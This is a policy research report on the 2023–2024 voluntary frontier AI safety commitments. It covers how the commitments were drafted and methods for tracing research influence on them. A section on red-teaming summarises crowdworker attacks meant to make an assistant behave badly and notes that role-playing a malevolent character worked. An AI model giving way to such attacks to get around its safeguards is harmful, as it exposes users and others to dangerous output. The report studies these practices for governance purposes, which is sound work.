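# From governance research to the voluntary frontier AI commitments of 2023 and 2024

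## The three government texts and what they ask of companies

In 2023 and 2024 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea brokered or published three texts on how companies should manage the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary pledges, known as the White House commitments. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which this report usually calls the UK processes document, lists options for company safety policies. It came out on 27 October, a few days before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies had accepted.

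Academics, think tanks and evaluation groups had proposed many of the practices in these texts before the texts were written, including outside testing of models, tests for dangerous abilities, and risk limits that a company sets in advance. A match between a proposal and a later government text does not establish that one led to the other, since companies may already have adopted the practice, or the same events may have pushed researchers and officials towards the same idea. Judging how far research shaped the three texts starts with what they contain.

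### Promises without a statute behind them

In a voluntary, government-brokered commitment, a company publicly promises conduct that no law requires, on terms it has agreed with a government. The government supplies the occasion, the publicity and some pressure, but no licence depends on the promise and no fixed penalty follows if the company breaks it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that, for the American commitments, the White House also set up no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. An opinion piece in the Press Herald, *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023), remarked that the document online had no letterhead, signature or date.

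In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the White House called the companies' pledges only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, built on the pledges. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but nobody undid the pledges, as Wang and colleagues observe.

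The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the pledges have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its promises to consumers, including promises to follow voluntary principles. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two voluntary US-EU schemes on data transfers. Senior people from all seven companies affirmed the AI pledges at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. The firm concedes that a promise to be "developing" or "prioritizing" something is hard to break. On this theory, the FTC could most easily enforce the pledges to test models and to report their limitations, and could hardly enforce the vaguer ones.

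The UK processes document has even less force because nobody promised anything in it. The UK government wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and described it as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations. The Seoul commitments returned to the American model of public pledges. When a reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

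*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several forms of AI governance, rates voluntary commitments by AI companies as failing on four of its six criteria and strained on the other two. Its main criticism is that the companies design the commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria, and can then revise the result on their own. This criticism applies more to the policies that companies write for themselves under the Seoul commitments than to the White House list, whose wording a government issued. The paper also acknowledges that these companies have spent more on safety than any law required.

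Two American states later passed binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Both laws are closer to the Seoul commitments than to the White House list.

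### Who signed

| Date | Text | Companies that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
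| 26 July 2024 | White House commitments | Apple |
| February 2025 | Seoul commitments | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight companies added in September 2023, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) names Apple. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four late additions to the Seoul list.

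Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already accepted the White House commitments. These were all seven companies that signed in July 2023, as well as Cohere and IBM. Of the other seven Seoul signatories, xAI was American and the rest came from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, France and China. Six White House signatories (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) were not among the twenty companies on the Seoul list in February 2025. Wang and colleagues note that some White House signatories largely do not develop models, which may partly explain these absences.

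### The White House list

The eight items, in the order of the July text, are these:

1. Red-team models, inside and outside the company. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to misuse or break it. The risks to cover include weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying models and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
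3. Protect unreleased model weights against theft from outside and inside. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or other means for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. Text is not covered.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, its limitations, its proper and improper uses and the results of safety tests.
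7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the eight items are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An outsider can check whether a company has a bounty programme, but almost any large developer can claim to support research on social problems. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text that could be clearly judged as met or unmet, so they had to break the items into thirty yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

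A scope clause narrows the list further. Where an item mentions particular models, the July version applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The clause therefore excluded GPT-4 and any new model that only equalled it. On a literal reading, a company behind its rivals could have kept releasing new models without having to red-team them or report on them.

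The clause changed for the second group of companies. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the threshold is the signing company's own most advanced model, so a company behind the frontier takes on duties when it produces a better one. Other September edits loosened the commitments. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, and companies had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence in the preamble recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in making an AI system.

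### The nine processes in the UK document

The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit and wrote the UK processes document as a companion for readers of those policies. The document covers frontier AI, which the government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition is wider than the White House clause because it includes the best models already on the market.

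The first of the nine processes is responsible capability scaling. A company following it assesses the risks of a model before building or releasing it, and sets risk thresholds, meaning levels of risk beyond which it will not go without further protections. It decides in advance which protections belong to each threshold, and prepares to pause if it reaches a threshold without them. The next six are:

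- model evaluations and red-teaming
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI

The last two processes are preventing and monitoring misuse, and controls and audits of training data. The government proposed both as additions to what companies had already promised. Kelley Drye had singled out training data as a gap in the White House list of pledges.

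On most topics the British text is far more detailed than the American one. The July pledge on red-teaming, for instance, mentions only "drawing on independent domain experts". The UK processes document lists several practices for third-party testing, in which people independent of the developer test a model: giving the testers enough time, letting them adjust the model through further training, giving them access to versions without safety measures, and leaving them free to discuss the results. It also describes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping a user build a biological weapon. But the document is only a list of options, so it did not oblige companies to adopt any of these practices.

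### Three outcomes and eight paragraphs at Seoul

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from when it listed sixteen companies. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The other commitments are grouped under three outcomes.

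Outcome 1 covers risk management (paragraphs I to V). Companies assess risks across the life of a model, including before release (I). They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections (II), and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III). They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", commit not to develop or deploy the model at all (IV). They also keep investing in their ability to do these things (V). Outcome 2 is accountability, which covers internal governance, roles and resources (VI). Outcome 3 is transparency. Companies publish information on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree (VII), and they explain what role, if any, outsiders play in the process (VIII).

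Paragraph IV has the strongest wording in any of the three texts, but paragraph II lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". A company that sets a threshold very high therefore gives up little by promising to stop there.

### What passed from one text to the next

The UK government wrote that many leading companies had committed to six of its nine processes in July 2023. The White House list has eight items, but the British document combines information sharing and public reporting under one heading and has no separate process for the pledge to address society's greatest challenges. The Seoul preamble repeats all eight White House items, including that pledge, as "current best practices related to frontier AI safety", in the original order and often in the original words. For example, companies at Seoul again promised to "invest in cybersecurity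 and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", which is the exact wording of the third White House item's heading.

The Seoul commitments reuse language from the US commitments of July 2023, with small changes that show a shift in emphasis. The US text called for red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security, while the Seoul text called for it for "severe and novel threats". The Seoul items on public reporting and research drop the phrases about fairness, bias and privacy but keep research on societal risks. The governments described the Seoul commitments as building on the US ones, among others, in their announcement, published by the UK government as *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK and South Korea were both among the twenty governments that the White House said it had consulted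 while developing the US commitments.

Because of this copying, the reappearance of red-teaming or bug bounties at Seoul is not new evidence that researchers had persuaded anyone. The drafters already had the White House list, and more than half of the companies had agreed to it. Tracing the influence of research on those eight practices means looking at where the first list came from, in the months before July 2023 when the White House negotiated with the companies.

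The White House list of July 2023 has no thresholds, so their origin needs a separate explanation. They appear in the UK processes document of October 2023 and then, as a promise, in the Seoul commitments. In September 2023, a month before the UK document, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a safety framework that ties specified protections to specified levels of model capability and sets out what happens if those protections are missing. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Anthropic developed the policy with an evaluation group now called METR. The second question is whether the thresholds at Seoul came from that policy, from earlier research or from officials' own thinking.

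### The research bodies

Six organisations recur among the possible sources. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at the University of Oxford, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, and was called ARC Evals until late 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that works on technology and national security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. RAND is a large American research organisation that has long worked for the US military. The Ada Lovelace Institute, also in London, studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a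 charitable trust, set it up.

Two of the six appear in the Seoul announcement. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, called the commitments "a crucial and historic step forward", and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the agreement to set out red lines. The UK government published their statements alongside those of about twenty company executives, academics and others. So the governments valued both organisations' endorsement, but a quotation in a press release is very weak evidence that either organisation contributed to the text.

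## How to test whether research influenced a policy

Research organisations that claim to have shaped a policy can usually show that their paper came out first and that the policy resembles it, but this isn't enough to establish influence. Many people were recommending tests, disclosure and security for AI models by the middle of 2023, and some of them were bound to publish before the governments did, even if nobody in government had read their work.

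### Why a match proves little

Two things can rise and fall together because a third drives both. In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, Van Evera (1997) gives the example of mittens and snow blowers, whose monthly sales correlate closely in the northern United States because winter weather drives both. In AI policy, the most likely common cause is OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. These releases gave researchers something to write about and governments a reason to act. A researcher and an official who both saw a chatbot give dangerous instructions could independently conclude that someone should test such systems before release.

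A paper and a pledge may also match because both describe what the same few companies already do. Officials negotiating a voluntary pledge have good reason to start from existing practice, because companies will agree to that most readily. Researchers who write about good practice also look at the leading companies.

Employees of AI companies have co-written some of the research on frontier AI. If such a paper recommends a practice and the employer later pledges it, the idea may have reached the government through the company's negotiators. The outside co-authors might still have persuaded their colleagues at the company, but the match between the paper and the pledge is not enough to show this.

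Governments can also influence researchers. Officials commission studies, invite comments on their plans and talk to think tanks before they announce anything, and a think tank that expects a pledge on testing will want to publish on testing. Publication dates are therefore a poor guide to who influenced whom. Even a paper published a week after a pledge may have affected it, because researchers often circulate drafts for months before publication.

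Much of the evidence for influence comes from the organisations that claim it. They know their own contacts best, but they need to show results to donors and have little reason to list the papers that led nowhere. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), for example, lists citations in congressional testimony and temporary staff postings to a British ministry as progress. Outsiders can often confirm that such things happened, but it is much harder to check whether a policy would have been different without them. Self-reporting can also understate influence, because organisations may not be free to mention advice they gave officials in confidence.

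### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by comparing the evidence with what we would expect to find under each rival explanation. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence.

Testing for influence starts with a claim specific enough to be shown false. In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) warns against testing the broad statement that one organisation influenced another's policy. She recommends naming the document, how officials used it, and the section of the policy that resulted. For the White House commitments, such a claim might be that the officials who drafted the pledge on model weights took it from a particular paper.

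The investigator then splits the claim into links. In this case there might be four:

- The researchers made the proposal before the drafters settled the text.
- The proposal reached a drafter.
- The drafter used it.
- It survived negotiation with the companies.

*Process-Tracing Methods*, by Beach and Pedersen, treats every part of a causal chain as necessary, so the conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest part. It may be weaker, because if each of four independent links is 80 per cent likely, the whole chain is only 41 per cent likely. Different links also have different rival explanations. An email may settle whether the paper reached an official, but whether she wrote the pledge because of it depends on what companies and colleagues had told her in the same weeks.

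Evidence for each link differs in strength. Van Evera sorts tests by two properties of the prediction behind them. A prediction is certain if the evidence must appear when the explanation is true, and unique if no other known explanation predicts the same evidence. Combining the two properties gives four tests:

- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither certain nor unique. If the author of a paper attended a meeting at the ministry, that slightly favours influence, but people attend many meetings that change nothing.
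- A hoop test is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Being elsewhere clears him, while being in town proves very little. A proposal must likewise have existed, at least as a draft, before officials settled the policy.
- A smoking-gun test is unique but not certain. An email in which an official pastes a paragraph from the paper into the draft pledge would nearly settle the matter. Failing to find one costs the claim little, because most such emails never become public.
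- A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique, like a security film that shows the bank robbers' faces. The equivalent here would be a complete drafting record with the source of every sentence. Van Evera notes that such tests are rare, and that most predictions yield only straws in the wind.

The same piece of evidence can fall under different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. In Collier's example, Holmes finds an unusual surgical knife on a dead racehorse trainer. If the knife is exceptionally odd, it is a smoking gun for the theory that the trainer meant to harm the horse, but if it is only somewhat odd, it is a straw in the wind. Mahoney, another political scientist, argues more generally that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them.

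Missing evidence raises a similar problem. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether a conspiracy of American leaders caused the war with Spain in 1898. Some historians reject the theory because the leaders' diaries and letters never mention a plot, and its defenders reply that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree about how certain it is that a plot would have left a record. A short public pledge usually has no footnotes, so a missing citation is very weak evidence that a paper had no influence. It would be much stronger evidence if a full set of the drafters' emails never mentioned the paper.

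### A worked example with invented numbers

The four tests mark points on a scale, and Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on it. The rule needs a prior, which is how likely the claim seemed before the evidence came in. It also needs two likelihoods, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

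Updated belief = (prior × likelihood if true) ÷ [(prior × likelihood if true) + ((1 − prior) × likelihood if false)]

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a paper influenced a pledge, then notices a distinctive phrase from the paper in the pledge. She puts the chance of the phrase appearing at 0.60 if the paper had influence and at 0.15 if it had none. In 1,000 such cases, the paper would have influenced 300 pledges, and the phrase would appear in 180 of those and in 105 of the other 700. The paper would have influenced 180 of the 285 pledges with the phrase, so her estimate rises from 0.30 to about 0.63.

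She now learns that companies were already using the phrase in their own documents. They helped word the pledge, so the phrase could easily have got there without the paper. She therefore raises the likelihood of seeing the phrase without influence from 0.15 to 0.50. It would now appear in 350 of the 700 cases without influence, and the paper would have influenced only 180 of the 530 pledges that contain it. Finding the phrase now raises her belief in influence only to about 0.34, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

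The result also depends on the prior. With the original likelihoods, an investigator who began with a prior of 0.10 would end at 0.31, and one who began at 0.60 would end at 0.86. Where scholars disagree about the prior, Beach and Pedersen advise choosing a cautious one that favours the rival explanations.

Befani applies the rule to policy influence, using her own estimates for three kinds of evidence. Every row of the table starts from a prior of 0.50, and the last column is calculated from her estimates.

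| Evidence | Likelihood if influence occurred | Likelihood if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar content | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Large amounts of identical text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Confidential drafts shared in advance | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Similar content is a hoop test. A complete lack of resemblance between the policy and the paper nearly rules out the claim, but resemblance adds little support because several institutions may hold the same view. Identical text is the strongest evidence of the three. Befani's figures are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and they are useful mainly because critics can see exactly what to dispute. Someone who thinks officials and researchers often use the same stock phrases can challenge the 0.05 and recalculate.

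If the three pieces of evidence were independent, finding all of them would raise belief to about 0.99. Befani doubts that they are, since people who exchange drafts are more likely to produce similar documents anyway. She suggests treating overlapping evidence as one observation. Weak evidence adds up quickly if it is independent. Six such clues, each with a 0.60 probability of being found if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, would raise belief from 0.50 to 0.92. But if six officials attended the same meetings and repeat an agreed account, their testimony is closer to one clue than six.

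Befani also describes how evaluators mislead themselves. They look harder for links to the organisation they are studying than for links to others, forget that another group published something similar, or take a friendly official's word as proof. These mistakes make the evidence seem less likely under rival explanations than it was. She therefore distrusts low estimates of that likelihood more than high ones, and is suspicious when every piece of evidence supports the claim.

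Tracing a policy back to a paper does not show that the paper was the only cause. Beach and Pedersen point out that finding one mechanism at work does not exclude others that contributed to the same result. For example, an official may have read the paper, heard the same idea from two companies and worried about a news story, all in one month.

### Contribution analysis

Evaluators who study a programme's effects often ask whether it contributed to a result alongside other causes, instead of whether it produced the result alone. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a brief that the evaluator John Mayne wrote for an initiative on agricultural research, sets out a method in six steps:

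1. Set out the question of cause and effect, and identify what else might have produced the result.
2. Write down a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the programme should lead to the result, with the assumptions and risks at each step.
3. Gather the existing evidence on those steps, on the assumptions and on the other factors.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and look for its weak points.
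5. Collect new evidence on the weak points.
6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if doubts remain.

Mayne distinguishes between what a programme controls, what it influences directly and what it influences only indirectly. A think tank controls its papers and briefings and directly influences the officials it meets. Any influence on the pledge that companies sign is indirect, because the think tank has less contact with the people who decide and many other factors affect their decisions. A list of papers and meetings covers only the first two categories. Mayne notes that an evaluator of a vaccination programme may infer immunity from the number of vaccinations, because earlier programmes have established the link. An evaluator can't infer influence in the same way from the publication of a policy paper.

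The method requires an organisation to state how its work was supposed to matter before claiming that it did, and to consider other influences from the start. But because it starts with the programme and builds a story around it, it can overstate the programme's role. One of Mayne's checks is whether stakeholders agree with the story, but in politics they may share an interest in a flattering one. For example, a ministry and the experts it consulted may both like to say that the ministry listened.

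Contribution analysis also doesn't measure how much of a result is due to each actor. *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from the evaluation consultancy Itad, describes it as poorly suited to establishing attribution and better suited to describing the different roles that actors played. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combine it with the tests described above, using process tracing to test the links in the theory of change. They aim to raise or lower confidence that a programme had an impact, without measuring the size of that impact.

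Evaluators have used these methods on policy work outside AI. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies a version called contribution tracing to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. *Clearing the fog* (2020), from IIED, a British environment and development research institute, draws on similar work in Uganda. It argues that evaluators of policy change should ask whether a clearly defined process took place, because a comparison with a world without the programme cannot capture all the factors involved.

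### Where the evidence comes from

Process tracing and contribution analysis are ways of weighing evidence, but an investigator has to find the evidence first. The easiest way to start is to compare texts. The investigator takes the earliest dated version of a proposal, lists the phrases and details it shares with the policy, searches for each in older documents, including company policies and technical standards, and discards any that were already common. A long sentence, an odd exception or the same list in the same order is stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared term such as "red-teaming", which cybersecurity specialists were using long before. The heading on model weights in the Seoul commitments, copied from the White House list, is a match of this kind. Matches with research papers will rarely be so clear, because drafters rephrase what they borrow. Text comparison also cannot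 show whether one document copied the other or both drew on a third.

Citation tracking means searching policy documents for references to research, by hand or with databases that index the documents. A citation shows that somebody involved in the document knew of the work, but not when they found it, and officials sometimes decide first and look for supporting references afterwards. A footnote beside a specific recommendation is better evidence of influence than an entry in a long bibliography. A citation in testimony to a legislature shows what the witness had read, but the legislators may not have read it. The method also works better for long reports than for pledges, which seldom cite anything.

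Another approach is to build a dated timeline of who worked where, including secondments, advisory posts and moves between think tanks, companies and government. This can show that someone who knew the proposal well was present when officials wrote the policy. It can also rule out an appointment as a channel of influence if the person started after the text was final. But it can't show whether anyone used their position to influence the policy. Governments also hire people who already share their views, so an appointment may be a result of the official position rather than its cause.

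Interviews can uncover conversations that nobody wrote down, but people may misremember events or have reasons to shade their accounts. Researchers may want credit, officials may want to look well advised or independent, and companies may prefer to say that they were already doing what they committed to. An interviewer can reduce these problems by asking where a commitment came from before naming any paper, and by speaking separately to people with opposed interests. An official who credits a rival organisation, or a researcher who says that her own work made no difference, is more believable than someone whose answer makes them look good.

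Requests for government records can produce emails and drafts that would be strong evidence of influence, but the law restricts access to the most useful ones. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not the president's closest advisers. Their papers fall under the Presidential Records Act, which opens them to public requests only five years after an administration ends, so requests for Biden White House papers cannot begin before January 2030. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold material about how policy was made when they judge that the public interest favours doing so. Neither freedom of information act covers the companies' own files.

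### When influence is slow

All these methods work best when a particular paper affects a particular text within months. Two well-known theories in political science describe something slower.

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of evaluation, argued in the late 1970s that research seldom settles a specific decision. More often its concepts spread gradually among officials and change how they see a problem, a process she called enlightenment. An official may come to think of advanced AI in terms of dangerous capabilities without being able to name a study that persuaded her. On this view, a research field could shape a policy deeply even if the drafters read none of its papers in the year they wrote the policy.

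In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that attract attention, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as a change of government. Specialists may revise and promote a proposal for years with no result. When the streams come together, a "policy window" briefly opens, and politicians who need a response take up a proposal that has already been developed.

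Under Kingdon's theory, the release of ChatGPT can explain why governments acted in 2023, while research can explain part of what they wrote. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorses the political scientist Sherry Zaks's argument that explanations that seem to compete are not always mutually exclusive. The release of ChatGPT counts against research influence only if officials would have written the same text without the research.

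Both theories are plausible but hard to refute. Weiss's theory is consistent with officials remembering no research, because people forget where ideas came from as the ideas spread. Kingdon's is consistent with a proposal going nowhere for ten years, because the window may not have opened. In Van Evera's terms, the predictions have little certainty, so a failed prediction barely weakens either theory. An organisation can therefore use either one to claim credit for nearly any policy it likes.

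Weiss's and Kingdon's accounts do have some consequences that an investigator can check. If Weiss is right about a case, officials should have started using the researchers' concepts before they wrote the policy, and those with more exposure to the research should have done so earlier. If Kingdon is right, the proposal should have been circulating in fairly finished form before the event that opened the policy window, and officials should have chosen from existing options. A proposal that researchers first wrote down after the event fits his account much less well. Even if a case passes these checks, they are stronger evidence that a community of researchers influenced the policy than that any one organisation did.

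### Questions for each case

Four questions apply to every practice in the White House, UK and Seoul texts:

- Timing: did the proposal exist, at least as a draft, before officials settled the wording of the policy? A negative answer nearly rules out direct influence. A positive one leaves the claim open.
- Distinctive wording: does the policy share a phrase, a structure or an unusual detail with the research that was rare in earlier documents, including those of the companies?
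- A documented channel: is there a dated record, such as a citation, a secondment, a meeting or a shared draft, that connects the proposal to someone who worked on the policy?
- Rival explanations: how likely would the same evidence be if the idea had come from company practice, from company co-authors, from officials themselves or from a common response to ChatGPT and GPT-4?

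## Red-teaming and bug bounties in the White House commitments

The first White House commitment asks companies to red-team their own systems for weaknesses, and the fourth asks them to reward outsiders who report flaws. The AI industry borrowed both practices from computer security, so it is hard to credit any one AI paper with either pledge.

### From war games to language models

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the ideas behind red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. By the 1960s the US military used the term "red team" for a group that modelled Soviet behaviour, against a blue team representing the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice. A security red team works out who might attack a system and where it is vulnerable, while in a penetration test hired experts actively try to find holes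 in it. Some specialists insist that a red-team exercise is not an audit, because people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses.

Bug bounties come from the same field. A company pays outsiders who report flaws, which gives them a legal alternative to publishing or selling what they find. Brundage, Avin and colleagues noted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that such programmes had already paid out many millions of dollars.

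Staff at OpenAI and Google had helped to write a paper recommending red-teaming more than two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) claims that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. That may be true of the field as a whole.

### What researchers proposed in 2020

That paper was *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, and outsiders had no good way to check whether the organisations kept to them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make claims that other people could test against evidence, and offered ten recommendations to make this easier. Four of them concern institutions:

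- A coalition of interested groups should set up a task force to study how to run and pay for third-party audits.
- Developers should run red-team exercises and share their best practices and tools.
- Developers should try out bounties for people who find bias or safety problems.
- Developers should share more information about incidents in which an AI system caused harm or could have done.

The authors wrote that a growing number of companies already had red teams, though the methods were at an early stage and few developers had the relevant expertise. They therefore suggested a community of red-teamers from different organisations, who could share lessons and costs so that smaller firms could also afford good testing. They expected companies to worry about trade secrets, and they warned that testers who all worked the same way might miss the same problems and give everyone a false sense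 of security.

Bounties were meant to reach people a red team would not include. At the time, outsiders who noticed a biased or unsafe system had little incentive to report it to the company and no formal process for doing so, and some complained on social media or went to the press instead. JB Rubinovitz, one of the paper's authors, had already written about bounties for bias. The authors warned that the comparison with software bugs was imperfect, because a company can often patch a software flaw but may have no ready fix for a biased model. They thought it might still be worth paying for the report, so that users could at least learn of the problem.

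The paper proposed that a neutral third party collect incident reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the companies' names. Otherwise, a company that discloses a failure bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors share the benefit. The paper proposed nothing on audits beyond the task force.

Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google. Four came from CSET, two from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, and one from RAND. Five belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed GovAI. One of the OpenAI authors, Elizabeth Barnes, later founded METR. For all but the five lead authors, being listed did not mean endorsing the whole report. The paper is partly outside research and partly the work of employees at OpenAI and Google, which signed the White House commitments three years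 later.

### What companies were already doing

Two of the OpenAI authors, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, moved to Anthropic and worked on its red-teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to get a bad reply and produced data for training a second model to score replies for harmlessness. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks it collected.

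The assistant ran on models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and the workers did not know which version they were attacking. The researchers compared four designs:

- a plain language model, with a single sample conversation to show it the format
- the same model with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the scoring model rated least harmful
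- a model trained through reinforcement learning to earn good ratings from the scoring model

The sample conversations gave no clear protection, even though they had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts. People who adapted their attacks found weaknesses that a fixed test had missed. The models trained through reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other designs showed no such trend. Choosing the best of 16 replies gave the strongest protection, but the models that did this tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. Across all the models, workers reported success about 35 per cent of the time.

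The study also showed how unreliable this kind of testing can be. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and a few recycled templates to earn money faster. Nobody tried to get the assistant to write malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character worked, but the workers' data contained no such attacks. Reviewers who re-rated 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The workers could not be expected to judge whether bomb-making instructions were accurate, so the researchers suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge.

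OpenAI had already used outside specialists to test its image generator DALL-E 2 and later GPT-4. According to Feffer and colleagues, the company tested GPT-4 in repeated rounds for six to seven months before release, using early findings to decide where to look next. OpenAI published some examples of harmful answers but not the full set of attacks. ARC, METR's parent organisation at the time, tested whether the model could act on its own.

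The same review describes red-teaming by Microsoft on its Bing chatbot and by Google's DeepMind on its Gopher model. In the DeepMind exercise, other language models wrote the attacks. All four companies that the White House invited to its first meeting with AI chief executives therefore had some experience of red-teaming by the time of the July pledge. The six exercises in the review were not a representative sample, so Amazon, Meta and Inflection may also have done some.

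Less evidence connects the signatories to bounties for unsafe AI behaviour. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) lists a contest in which Twitter invited outsiders to find algorithmic bias, but Twitter did not sign the commitments. The fourth commitment mentions companies' "existing bug bounty programs", which suggests that at least some signatories already paid for reports of ordinary security flaws.

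### From the May meeting to the July list

The evening before the meeting with the chief executives, a senior official previewed it for reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). Asked whether the administration trusted the companies, the official replied that many had already spoken about their responsibilities and that the White House wanted to discuss "how they're going to fulfill those pledges". So before any negotiation over the July list became public, officials were planning to start from the companies' own statements.

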